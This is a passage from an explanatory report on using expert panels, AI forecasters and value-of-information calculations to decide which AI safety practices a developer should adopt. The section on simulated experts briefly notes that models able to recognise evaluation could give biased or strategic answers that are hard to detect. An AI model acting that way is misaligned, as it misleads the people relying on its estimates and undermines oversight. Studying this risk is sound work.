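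For AI safety, good test questions could come from finished but unpublished experiments. Before the trial with 153 novices was published, an organiser who had seen the results could have asked biosecurity experts to predict them, then given less weight to those who were far off. But experts who are accurate about laboratory work may not be accurate about audits. With only a few loosely related test questions, it seems safer to use the scores to exclude very poor performers and weight everyone else equally. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends structured elicitation with calibration, and its research priorities include making this easier to scale up.

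### AI models as stand-ins for experts

An AI model can produce estimates in minutes and costs far less than a month of a specialist's time. Murray and colleagues simulated a panel alongside their human one. They gave a language model five detailed profiles of cybersecurity experts, such as an experienced leader of simulated attacks on large companies, and averaged the five estimates. When they ran the model with two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, its estimates of how much AI helps attackers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Its estimates also followed the same trend as those of one of two human groups. These checks show that the model is consistent, which is necessary for accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

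The best evidence in favour of AI panels comes from forecasting. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI systems had probably become as good as skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. The article is by someone who works with an AI forecasting company and who had said a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. It still describes the tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons.

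*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares professional forecasters with bots more directly. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Anyone who wants AI forecasts should therefore choose a few systems with good records instead of polling every available model.

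Models do much worse at judging safety research. In the TASTE benchmark, a model has to pick which proposal in each of 92 pairs experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

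Some of the gap may come from the format. Fable 5 reached 69% when the two proposals answered different research questions, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal fits its question. Also, nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded, so a model's choice could occasionally be right when it differs from the researchers' preference.

If we take the researchers' preferences as correct, the difference between 60% and 77% greatly affects the value of information. Suppose the sceptical reader, with p = 30% and a threshold of 40%, could consult a source that is right 77% of the time whether or not the audit works. An endorsement would raise p to 59%, and the source would be worth 7.4 units. If the source were right only 60% of the time, an endorsement would raise p to 39%, which is still below the threshold, so the source would be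 worth nothing.

Forecasting tournaments and TASTE test different skills. The answers to tournament questions arrive within months, and a model can do well by finding base rates and reading far more news than a person could. Asking whether an audit would catch a fault nobody has seen yet is more like a TASTE question, with little history to look up. A developer could sensibly use AI forecasters to estimate how likely a regulator is to require audits, or how often inspections catch faults in other industries, and still ask people whether the audit will work.

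#### Panels of models that make the same mistakes

Combining several models helps less than combining several people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could count as more than about 2.6. Comparable figures for the human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions.

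The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member. Nine independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

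Spiro found an even higher correlation, 0.77, among the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions. With errors that correlated, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Today's models are far more accurate than those, which date from 2024 or so, but their errors may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to have more highly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the measure, when small models estimated unknown quantities. It also finds that repeated answers from one model vary independently around that model's own average error, so averaging them removes the random variation but leaves the model's bias. Giving one model five expert profiles may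 add some variety, but all five sets of answers rely on the same training data.

A single AI forecaster could still be a useful addition to a human panel if it makes different mistakes. In the example with a normal prior, adding one AI estimate with an error of 40, unrelated to the humans' errors, would raise the value of a 51-person panel from 1.7 units to 2.0. That increase is over ten times what 51 more people from the same field would add. But the AI's errors may be related to the humans' errors. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release closely resembled the models' biases across five subject areas, perhaps because the models had learned them from human writing. This is weak evidence because it covers only five areas.

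Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that simulated experts were valid, while others wanted to test them because human experts are so scarce. One problem, which Jackson and colleagues call circularity, is that an AI model would be estimating the risks of systems built in the same way as itself. As models become better at recognising when someone is evaluating AI, their answers could become biased, or even strategic, in ways that are hard to detect without outside data. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more than an equally accurate AI panel. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining AI estimates with human oversight and putting AI "experts" through the same structured process as people.

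### Testing the practice instead

A developer can also test a practice instead of asking people about it. For example, it could plant faults in an old model and see whether outside auditors find them. Suppose this trial gives a positive result 95% of the time if auditing works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. With c = 60 and p = 50%, as in the first case, the trial is worth 16 units, more than twice as much as the panel.

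The trial also costs more than the panel. If the trial costs 10 units and the panel 0.2, the panel has a slightly higher net value for a single release, 6.8 compared with 6. If the result also applies to the next release, the trial has the higher net value, 22 compared with 13.8, because the developer pays for it once and uses its result twice.

For a single release, the best plan is to ask the panel first and run the trial only if the panel says "works". The trial is then worth 13.3 units, because p, the probability that the practice works, is 73%, and the developer would otherwise spend 60 units on a practice that may well be useless. If the panel gives a negative answer, p is 22% and the trial would be worth 3.8 units, less than its price. The plan has a net value of 8.6 units, provided that the panel and the trial don't tend to go wrong for the same reasons.

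Murray and colleagues consider red teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive evidence about a model's dangers. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without AI. But both methods are expensive, and their results apply to one model and soon go out of date. Murray and colleagues therefore relied on benchmarks, which are cheap and work for many models, and asked experts to judge what the scores mean for real attacks. A panel can also consider models that don't exist yet, which can't be tested in a trial.

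Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate them against, and suggest using uplift trials to check individual parts of a risk model. The trial with 153 novices checked one such part. A trial audit with planted faults could do the same for auditing, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. To allow for this, the developer should lower the 95% or raise the 10% before deciding what the trial is worth.

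## Choosing which practices and questions to ask about

Both the panel and the trial audit address whether auditing works. A developer might gain more by finding out what an audit costs, or by asking about a different practice. Since few experts can answer such questions well, the developer should choose carefully what to ask them. (The numbers for the developer's practices and questions are again invented.)

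### Comparing questions with EVPPI

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning one uncertain quantity with certainty while the others stay uncertain. To calculate it, the developer takes each value the quantity might have, finds the best option given that value, and averages the results. It then subtracts what it would expect to gain without the information:

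EVPPI(x) = average over x of [value of the best option given x] − value of the best option now

*Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019) explains that data about a quantity can't be worth more than the EVPPI for that quantity. The EVPPI can therefore rule out individual questions, just as the EVPI can rule out whole studies.

Suppose a practice has a 90% chance of working and a benefit of B = 100 if it does. Its cost is equally likely to be 20 or 140. The expected benefit is 90 and the expected cost is 80, so the developer would adopt the practice and expect to gain 10.

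- If the developer learns whether the practice works, it adopts in the 90% of cases where it does and gains 20 on average. Its expected gain rises from 10 to 18, so the answer is worth 8.
- If it learns the cost, it adopts at 20, gaining 70, and declines at 140. Its expected gain rises to 35, so the answer is worth 25.
- If it learns both, it adopts only a working practice that costs 20. That has a 45% chance and brings a gain of 80, so its expected gain rises to 36 and the two answers together are worth 26.

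The separate values add up to 33, not 26. The mistakes the developer could make by adopting without either answer show why.

| Mistake | Chance | Loss | Average loss | Which answer would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a working practice that costs 140 | 45% | 40 | 18 | Cost |
| Adopting a useless practice that costs 20 | 5% | 20 | 1 | Effectiveness |
| Adopting a useless practice that costs 140 | 5% | 140 | 7 | Either |

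Either answer would prevent the mistake in the bottom row, so adding 8 and 25 counts those 7 units twice. Once the developer knows the cost, learning whether the practice works is worth only 1 more unit.

Cost is the better question here because the developer is already fairly sure that the practice works but has no idea whether it is affordable. If p rose to 99%, the effectiveness question would be worth only 0.8, while the cost question would still be worth 20.5. A strong prior doesn't always make the cost question more valuable, though. If p were 90% and the possible costs were 60 and 100, learning the cost would be worth 5, while learning whether the practice works would be worth 8.

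A developer who takes the 98% support for audits in the 2023 survey as strong evidence that audits work should next ask how much money and staff time they require, rather than ask again whether they work. The developer may not need a panel for this, because auditors can quote a fee and engineers can estimate their own time.

The probability p can also be split into parts. The careful and sceptical readers of that survey both gave the audit a 70% chance of being well run, but the careful reader gave a well-run audit a 71% chance of working and the sceptic gave it 43%. With B = 100 and c = 40, the answers are worth:

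| What the reader learns | Careful reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a well-run audit works | 11.4 | 12.9 |
| Whether this audit will be well run | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 20.0 | 18.0 |

For the careful reader, the two answers overlap, as in the previous example. They are worth more together than separately to the sceptic, because an audit looks clearly worthwhile to the sceptic only if both answers are favourable. Learning only that the audit will be well run hardly helps. The careful reader would gain as much from asking about execution as from asking about auditing in general, and the developer can partly settle the question of execution by writing access and time into the auditors' contract.

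These examples are small enough to work out by hand, but a risk model can have dozens of uncertain inputs. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015), in *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value*, compared ways of computing the EVPPI for such models and recommended one based on regression. The analyst runs the model many times with random inputs, then fits a curve showing how each option's net benefit varies with the input of interest. The analyst then uses the averages from the curve in the formula.

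### A conservation case

Wildlife managers have combined expert elicitation with this calculation. By 2009, a reintroduced population of whooping cranes in the eastern United States had produced 41 nests with eggs but only one chick that survived to fly. Nobody knew why the birds kept abandoning their nests. *Which uncertainty* (Runge, Converse and Lyons, 2011) describes a four-day workshop held to work out what the managers of a Wisconsin refuge should do and what they should study.

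The experts listed 34 possible causes. Each spread 34 points among them, and the group kept the eight with the highest totals. After discussing the evidence, the experts assigned a probability to each of the eight. Ten experts then predicted how seven strategies would affect the cranes, assuming each cause in turn, on four measures such as the number of young per pair. Each made 224 predictions and revised them over three rounds.

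Runge and colleagues combined the four measures into a score from 0 to 1. Restoring the refuge's meadows, which would give the birds more food, had the best average score, 0.590. If the managers could have learned the true cause before choosing, the average would have risen to 0.707. The EVPI was therefore 0.117, an improvement of about 20%. The table shows four of the eight hypotheses.

| Cause of nest failure | Experts' probability | Best strategy if true | Its score | Score for restoring meadows | Share of the EVPI |
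|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biting black flies | 29.1% | Stop removing eggs | 0.589 | 0.373 | 54% |
| Too little food on the refuge | 22.8% | Restore meadows | 0.992 | 0.992 | Under 1% |
| Disturbance by people | 10.0% | Swap eggs | 0.740 | 0.363 | 32% |
| Biologists removing eggs that seem abandoned | 4.4% | Swap eggs | 0.662 | 0.436 | 8% |

The experts considered food shortage more than twice as likely as human disturbance, but testing for it was worth almost nothing. The managers would restore the meadows even without a test, and that was the best response to a food shortage. Testing for human disturbance was worth far more, because restoring meadows would be a poor choice if people were disturbing the birds. A survey that only asked experts for the most probable causes would have wrongly ranked food shortage above disturbance as a priority for testing.

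The shares add up to 100% in this case, which Runge and colleagues say is rare. Ruling out any one cause would have left meadow restoration as the best choice, so a test had value only if it confirmed a cause. At most one cause could be confirmed.

The ranking depends on some strange predictions. The experts thought that if black flies were the problem, leaving eggs in the nests would help the cranes more than killing the flies would. Runge and colleagues couldn't tell whether the experts meant this, and suggest that fatigue or leftover misunderstandings might explain it. Killing the flies scored only 0.425 under the black fly hypothesis. If leaving eggs in the nests had scored no higher, testing that hypothesis would have been worth about three-quarters less, and human disturbance would have been the best thing to study. A developer who asks for hundreds of estimates should therefore go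 back to the experts to check the few that determine the ranking.

A developer could use the same layout for audits. The causes of failure might be that auditors get too little access, that they lack skill or that developers ignore their findings. The strategies would be different ways of setting up an audit. The most useful questions would be about causes that call for a different kind of audit from the one the developer already plans to buy.

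### How wording affects what an answer is worth

The EVPPI assumes a perfect answer. How far a real answer falls short of that depends partly on the wording of the question.

Suppose experts endorse 98% of worthwhile practices and 85% of others when asked whether each "should" be adopted. The likelihood ratio for an endorsement is 0.98/0.85, or 1.15, so it raises p from 50% to only 54%. The organiser could instead ask whether the expert would still recommend the practice if it delayed every release by a month. If experts say yes for 70% of worthwhile practices and 20% of others, the likelihood ratio is 3.5 and a yes raises p from 50% to 78%.

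| Question | p after a positive answer | p after a negative answer | Value if c = 60 | Value if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should developers adopt it? | 54% | 12% | 0 | 2.4 |
| Would you accept a month's delay for it? | 78% | 27% | 8 | 7 |

The values are for B = 100 and a prior of 50%. At a cost of 60, the developer leans against the practice, and agreement is too weak as evidence to change its choice. At a cost of 40, it leans towards the practice, so only disagreement could change its choice. Disagreement is quite informative because it comes from someone who nearly always agrees, but it happens only 8.5% of the time. Anyone reusing an old agreement survey should therefore look most closely at the few people who disagreed. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons, so their survey doesn't show why those people disagreed.

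About nine independent experts would have to agree on a weak question to provide as much evidence as one yes to the question about delay. If experts' errors are correlated at 0.3, a panel of any size counts as at most about three independent experts, so recruiting more people may never make up for a weak question.

One of The Unjournal's reviewers complained that the statements in the 2023 survey avoid trade-offs, and many of them do include words that make disagreement difficult. For example, developers should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions, take "adequate" measures against espionage, and pause if "sufficiently" dangerous capabilities appear. Nobody disagreed with the statement about safety restrictions. The statement that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones drew the most disagreement, and it has no such qualifier and a clear commercial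 cost. Experts may be more selective when a sacrifice is stated, or they may simply think this practice is worse.

The percentages in the example are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI safety practices. An organiser could get a rough estimate of the 85% by adding a few decoys, practices that sound sensible but are probably useless, and measuring the share of experts who endorse them. The organiser could also randomly give half the experts the agreement version and half the version with a delay, to see which one separates the decoys from the other practices.

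### Rewriting a vague question

The 2023 statement on outside audits reads, "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." An organiser could instead ask four questions about a ten-day audit with a stated level of access.

| Subject | New question | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | Of 100 models with a serious fault that the developer's tests missed, in how many would the auditors find it? | Gives a number for the decision model | Few people have relevant experience |
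| Cost | How many days of engineers' time would the audit use, and how long would it delay release? | Informs c, which agreement surveys leave out | Those who know may have an interest in the answer |
| Acceptable delay | What is the longest delay at which you would still recommend the audit? | Makes the expert weigh benefits against costs | Mixes beliefs about facts with values |
| Changing one's view | What finding in the next year would halve your estimate of how many faults auditors catch, and how likely is it? | Identifies useful research | Answers are slow to write and hard to combine |

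The question about effect size asks for a number because Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers it inadequate to describe uncertainty only in words. One expert may use "likely" to mean 60% and another to mean 90%. Morgan also warns that on some topics nobody knows enough to make an informed prediction. The organiser should let experts decline to answer, and ask for a range as well as a best guess.

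Asking directly how many faults auditors would find also avoids a problem with before-and-after estimates. In their 2025 survey, Saeri and colleagues found that safeguards lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe most for the risks with the highest initial estimates. They couldn't tell whether experts thought safeguards worked better against those risks or the estimates fell more only because they started higher.

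Adding detail also has disadvantages. Saeri and colleagues avoided specifics such as a percentage of GDP because these might anchor respondents on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. An expert told that an audit takes ten days may likewise treat ten days as normal. The expert's answer also applies only to that kind of audit, while an answer about a vaguer statement applies to many kinds.

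The organiser can use the longest delay an expert would accept to estimate how much benefit the expert expects. In the original example, an audit costs 25 units, plus 1.5 for each day of delay. An expert who agrees with those costs and would accept up to 30 days must think the audit has an expected benefit of 25 + 45 = 70 units. This could mean a 70% chance of a benefit of 100 or a 35% chance of a benefit of 200. The organiser needs the question about the size of the effect to tell these apart. Some experts may also name a long delay because they want AI development to slow down in general.

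If each of the four questions takes five minutes per practice, an expert would need nearly 17 hours to cover 50 practices, compared with 11 minutes for the median respondent in 2023. The organiser could instead give each of 51 experts five practices, which would take each expert 100 minutes and provide about five sets of answers per practice. At a correlation of 0.3, five experts count as 2.3 independent experts and 51 count as 3.2, so dividing up the practices would lose the equivalent of about one independent expert per practice.

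The original statement is still useful to a standards body that wants to know whether the field would support a requirement. Each person can respond to it in 15 seconds, and none of the new questions measures that support as directly.

### Finding better questions

Rewriting helps only if the organiser has picked a good subject. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for experts to propose the subjects themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute tested it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

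Interviewers spoke with 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to estimate the extinction risk, then to name events that would change the estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain date. They repeated this for later dates, assuming the earlier events had happened. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram of events with the updated risk after each one.

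A team of question writers, including the interviewers, turned the interviews into 75 precisely worded forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these answers, and rankings by people standing in for the experts, to choose 13 questions for a detailed survey. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of these, estimating how likely the event was and how it would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

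McCaslin and colleagues measured how much each question would be expected to change someone's belief. If u is the current probability of extinction and v is the probability after learning the answer, the size of the change is

D = v log(v/u) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − u))

They averaged D over the two possible answers, weighting each by its probability, then divided the result by the maximum any question could achieve for that person. A score of 100% would mean that the answer removed all uncertainty about extinction.

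| Question | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning keep doubling every two years? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will OpenAI announce that it has solved superintelligence alignment? | Forecasting platforms | 0.28% |
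| Will AI pass a particular Turing test? | Forecasting platforms | 0.27% |

Of the 13 interview-based questions in the final comparison, nine scored higher than all ten popular questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview-based ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform ones, and the difference was statistically significant. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

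The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, whose users choose questions they find interesting in themselves. Only seven or eight people rated each question, so one person's large update could dominate an average. A question's value also depended heavily on who answered it. The question of whether anyone will have built aligned human-level AI by 2070 scored nearly 15% among experts worried about AI, but only 0.37% among the more sceptical superforecasters.

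A question can score high even if its answer would not improve a decision. By the same measure, the invented question about a month's delay removes 19% of the uncertainty about whether a practice is worthwhile, and the agreement question removes 4%. But if the practice costs only 10, both questions are worth nothing to the developer, because even a negative answer leaves p above the 10% threshold. A developer who uses conditional trees to find questions should still calculate what the answers would be worth.

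The Unjournal's *Pivotal questions* describes a programme that starts by asking charities and funders which open questions most affect their choices. Staff rank the suggestions, make the wording precise and ask each organisation to state its beliefs in advance. They then select two to five relevant papers for each question, pay experts to evaluate them, and commission a report on what the research implies. Where possible, they also post the question on a forecasting site.

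A workshop in March 2026 looked at how to compare measures of wellbeing with measures of health, which could determine whether funders rank a mental health charity above or below malaria nets. Another question was whether cultivated meat can compete on price with ordinary meat. Published estimates for cultivated meat range from about $6 to $23 a pound. These questions were chosen because someone has money to allocate, which is a good sign that the answers could matter, although the programme relies on organisations to judge whether they do.

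The Unjournal also rates how precisely people word their questions. In its original announcement, it gave three out of ten to a question about whether AI "could" lead to "very bad outcomes". "Could" might mean a 10% chance or any imaginable scenario. The suggested replacement asks for the probability that at least 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period before 2100, and how that probability varies with spending on computing power for AI.

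The programme focuses on economics and other quantitative social science, and is less likely to take on technical AI safety. Its scope may therefore exclude the question of whether auditors can find hidden faults, but how much a month's delay costs a developer is an economic question. That kind of question was the more valuable in the example with uncertain costs.

### Screening a list of 50 practices

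A developer can't study 50 practices in depth, but someone who knows the business could write down a rough p, B and c for each in an hour or two. The EVPI formulas then give the most that further information about each practice could be worth. The developer can estimate how much of that value experts could provide by using the earlier panel, which endorses 80% of working practices and 30% of useless ones. The table shows both values for six practices from the 2023 list, with invented numbers.

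| Practice | B | c | p | Threshold | EVPI | Value of the panel | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for security incidents | 60 | 1 | 90% | 2% | 0.1 | 0 | Adopt |
| Notify other developers | 10 | 8 | 20% | 80% | 0.4 | 0 | Reject |
| Background checks | 5 | 2 | 40% | 40% | 1.2 | 0.6 | Ask if time allows |
| Staged release | 80 | 30 | 45% | 38% | 16.5 | 7 | Ask |
| Outside audit | 100 | 40 | 50% | 40% | 20 | 8 | Ask |
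| Avoid capability jumps | 300 | 250 | 40% | 83% | 20 | 0 | Reject for now |

The developer can adopt the incident plan and decline to notify its rivals without asking anyone. Background checks are exactly at their threshold, but a mistake would matter so little that the experts' time is better spent on staged release and audits.

Avoiding capability jumps has the same EVPI as the audit, but the panel's endorsement would raise p only to 64%, below the 83% threshold, so the developer shouldn't ask this panel about it. The developer should keep the practice on a list with others that need stronger evidence, because wrongly rejecting it would forgo 50 units.

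Rough numbers can put a practice in the wrong group, so the developer should also try the highest and lowest values it finds plausible. If a practice is clearly worth adopting at one end of the range and a close call at the other, it belongs on the list for further study. If even rough numbers are too hard to produce, the developer can do the analysis qualitatively. Lawson, Kalasz and colleagues (2022), in *Application of qualitative value of information to prioritize uncertainties*, did this to decide which uncertainties about a rare marsh bird to address. Runge and colleagues give two tests that would suit a qualitative analysis: whether an uncertainty affects which option is best, and whether research can reduce it.

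The conditional trees study shows how screening can go wrong. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues kept one question picked at random from those that had ranked low with both groups. It was about AI systems making purchases on their own. The superforecasters, who had done their own screening, again ranked it low, placing it last of the eight questions for 2030. The concerned experts, whose stand-ins had done the screening, placed it second of seven. The numbers are small, but the result suggests that the people who will use the answers should do the screening themselves. They should also study one or two rejected practices, chosen at random, to check whether they are screening out good ones.

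### Overlapping practices and limited budgets

The separate thresholds used so far don't work when two practices do the same job. Suppose an external red team costs 30, an audit costs 40, and each has an independent 50% chance of finding the same serious faults. Finding them is worth 100. The red team alone has an expected net benefit of 20, and the audit alone has one of 10, so both pass their own thresholds. But adopting both has an expected net benefit of only 75 − 70 = 5, because adding the audit to the red team raises the expected benefit by 25 and the cost by 40.

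The developer should therefore ask experts what an audit would find that the red team would miss. Perfect information about both practices is worth 30 units here, but treating them separately would give a total of 35.

Other practices work only in combination. Monitoring a released model does little good if nobody has a plan for switching it off, and the plan is useless if nobody notices the problem. Suppose monitoring costs 20 units, the plan costs 5, and together they have a 60% chance of preventing 60 units of harm. The pair has an expected net benefit of 11, but each practice alone would be a net loss. A developer that screened them separately would reject both, so it is better to treat them as one option and ask experts about the pair.

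Several practices may also depend on the same assumption. The 2023 survey includes outside audits, red teaming, bug bounties, access for independent researchers and scrutiny by rival companies, all of which rely on outsiders finding problems that insiders miss. A good answer to the question of whether outsiders do this could improve all five decisions, so asking it may be worth more than asking a detailed question about any one of the practices. With 50 practices there are more than a million billion possible combinations, so the developer should look for shared assumptions only among the practices left after screening and any that obviously belong together.

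When the budget is limited, the value of learning about one practice can depend on the others, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose the developer has only 40 units to spend and must choose between the audit and the staged release in the screening table. It would choose the audit, because its expected net benefit is 10 and the staged release's is 6. Learning whether the audit works is now worth 23 units instead of 20, because the developer could spend the money on the staged release if the audit doesn't work. Learning whether the staged release works is worth 18 instead of 16.5, because the developer would switch to it if it does.

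When many practices compete for the same money, it is easier to raise the threshold for all of them. If the developer's other safety spending brings 1.5 units of benefit for every unit spent, an audit that costs 40 has to bring an expected benefit of 60. Its threshold rises from 40% to 60%, and the careful reader, with p = 50%, should no longer buy it. The same change can make the decision close for a practice that was clearly worth adopting, so the developer should settle its budget before deciding which practices to ask experts about.

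## Deciding whether to wait, act now or do both

Once a developer has chosen which practices to ask experts about, it has to decide what to do until they answer. That can take a while. The Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risks ran from September to November 2025. During a survey of that length, the developer either goes without the practice or pays for one that may not work. (The numbers about the developer's practices are again invented.)

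### Three ways to spend a year

Suppose the benefit and cost of the practice with p = 0.9, B = 100 and c = 80 both build up evenly over a year. A developer who adopts it now can expect to gain 90 − 80 = 10 units. The panel described earlier had an EVSI of 2 for this practice, so a developer who had the panel's answer on the first day could expect 12. But suppose the answer takes three months.

| Choice | First three months | Remaining nine months | Total |
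|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, no survey | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Wait for the survey, then decide | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Adopt now, survey, withdraw if the answer is negative | 2.5 | 9 | 11.5 |

Waiting is worse than acting on the prior, even if the survey is free. The best choice is to act now and run the survey too, provided the survey costs less than the 1.5 units it adds. The 1.5 figure assumes that the developer would withdraw the programme after a negative answer. Managers may defend a programme they have just launched. If there is only an even chance that they would drop it, the survey is worth 0.75 units.

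The result is different for the practice with p = 0.5 and c = 60. Adopting it now would lose 10 units on average, so without a survey the developer would not adopt it. The panel's EVSI was 7 units for a full year, so waiting three months for the answer yields 5.25. Adopting the practice in the meantime would reduce that to 2.75. Waiting loses nothing here because the developer would not have used the practice during those months without the survey.

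Delay costs most when the prior already favours acting. If pB − c is positive, waiting for a free survey beats acting on the prior only when the wait takes up less than this share of the practice's useful life:

longest worthwhile wait = EVSI / (EVSI + pB − c)

For the first practice, the longest acceptable wait is 2/12 of a year, or two months. The audit with p = 50% and c = 40 has the same expected gain of 10, but the panel is worth 8 units, so a wait of just over five months would be acceptable. For a practice with p = 90% and c = 20, the panel is worth nothing, so no wait is acceptable, and a three-month delay would lose 17.5 units of expected gain.

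Waiting gives up a smaller share of the benefit when a practice stays useful for longer. If the first practice would be useful for five years, waiting three months for the survey yields 57 units, compared with 50 for acting on the prior alone. Adopting the practice now and surveying at the same time still yields the most, at 59.5 units. These figures also assume that the experts' answer stays true for five years.

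### Money that nobody can recover

Withdrawing a practice saves money only if its costs then stop. Suppose that 40 of the first practice's 80 units go on set-up, perhaps for a secure facility where auditors can work, and the other 40 on running costs over the year.

Adopting now still yields 10. After a negative survey, p falls to 72%, and the practice's expected benefit over the remaining nine months is 54 units, against running costs of 30 units. The developer has already spent the set-up money, so it should carry on as long as the expected benefit exceeds the running costs, as it does here. Since neither survey result would lead it to withdraw, the survey is worth nothing to a developer that has already adopted the practice.

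Waiting does badly too. After a favourable answer, the developer would pay the full set-up cost for only nine months of use and gain 72 − 70 = 2 units. The chance of that answer is 75%, so the expected gain from waiting is 1.5 units. This developer should adopt now and skip the survey.

In other cases an unrecoverable payment is a good reason to wait. For the audit with p = 50% and c = 40, if the survey takes only one month and the developer has to pay all 40 units at the start, acting now yields 10 and waiting yields 14.7. Waiting yields more because there is a 45% chance of a negative answer, which would save the developer the whole payment. If the cost built up evenly instead, the best plan would be to adopt at once and withdraw after a negative answer, which would yield 17.3.

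Developers have some control over this. In the secure facility example, a developer who could recover more than 60% of the set-up payment after three months would again do better to withdraw after a negative survey. Renting the facility, or putting a break clause in the contract, could therefore make a survey useful when it would otherwise be worthless.

### Option value

The economics of irreversible decisions starts with *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the basic model. In this model, a landowner can develop a tract of land now or in a second period but can never restore it, and will learn before the second period how much the undeveloped land is worth.

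In this example, the land is a forest and the values are invented. Farming it would bring 20 units in the first period and 100 in the second. Keeping the forest would bring 10 in the first period and then either 180 or nothing, with equal probability.

- Clearing the forest now yields 120.
- Keeping it for good yields 10 + 90 = 100 on average.
- Keeping it for now, and clearing it later only if it proves worthless, yields 10 + (180 + 100)/2 = 150.

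An analyst who compared only the first two options would wrongly recommend clearing the forest. Keeping it for one period lets the landowner use the new information, and the value of being able to do so is called option value.

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways. If the landowner kept the forest but had to make the second-period choice in advance, the best plan would yield 110, so learning is worth 40 once the forest has been kept. The second measure, which a landowner needs when deciding what to do today, is the net advantage of keeping the forest over clearing it at once. This is only 30, because keeping it gives up 10 units of first-period income. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) shows that the two measures are different quantities, although Fisher treated them as equivalent.

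According to the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, there is nothing to gain from delay if waiting won't resolve the uncertainty, because option value depends on learning.

The closest parallel in AI is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers can't recall an open-weight model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. A developer who withholds the weights this year can still publish them next year. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to take precautions early, even when publishing looks slightly better on average.

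Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that a pollution policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, both of which ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores. The money spent on the policy can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but the policy also prevents lasting damage, a "sunk benefit" that favours acting now.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which the choice between waiting and acting now is close. A policy costs $2 billion and prevents expected damage of $2.5 billion. In ten years, society will learn whether each ton of pollution does 50% less harm than people now expect or 50% more.

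| Assumption | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Cost unrecoverable, pollution decays by 2% a year | Wait | $87 million |
| Cost unrecoverable, pollution decays by 1% a year | Act now | $162 million |
| 90% of the cost recoverable, pollution decays by 2% a year | Act now | $98 million |

If society could recover less than 62.5% of the cost, abandoning the policy would not be worthwhile even after good news, so the option to abandon it would have no value. The second row is less clear evidence about irreversibility than it seems, because pollution that decays more slowly also does more damage, which raises the expected benefit from $2.5 billion to $3 billion.

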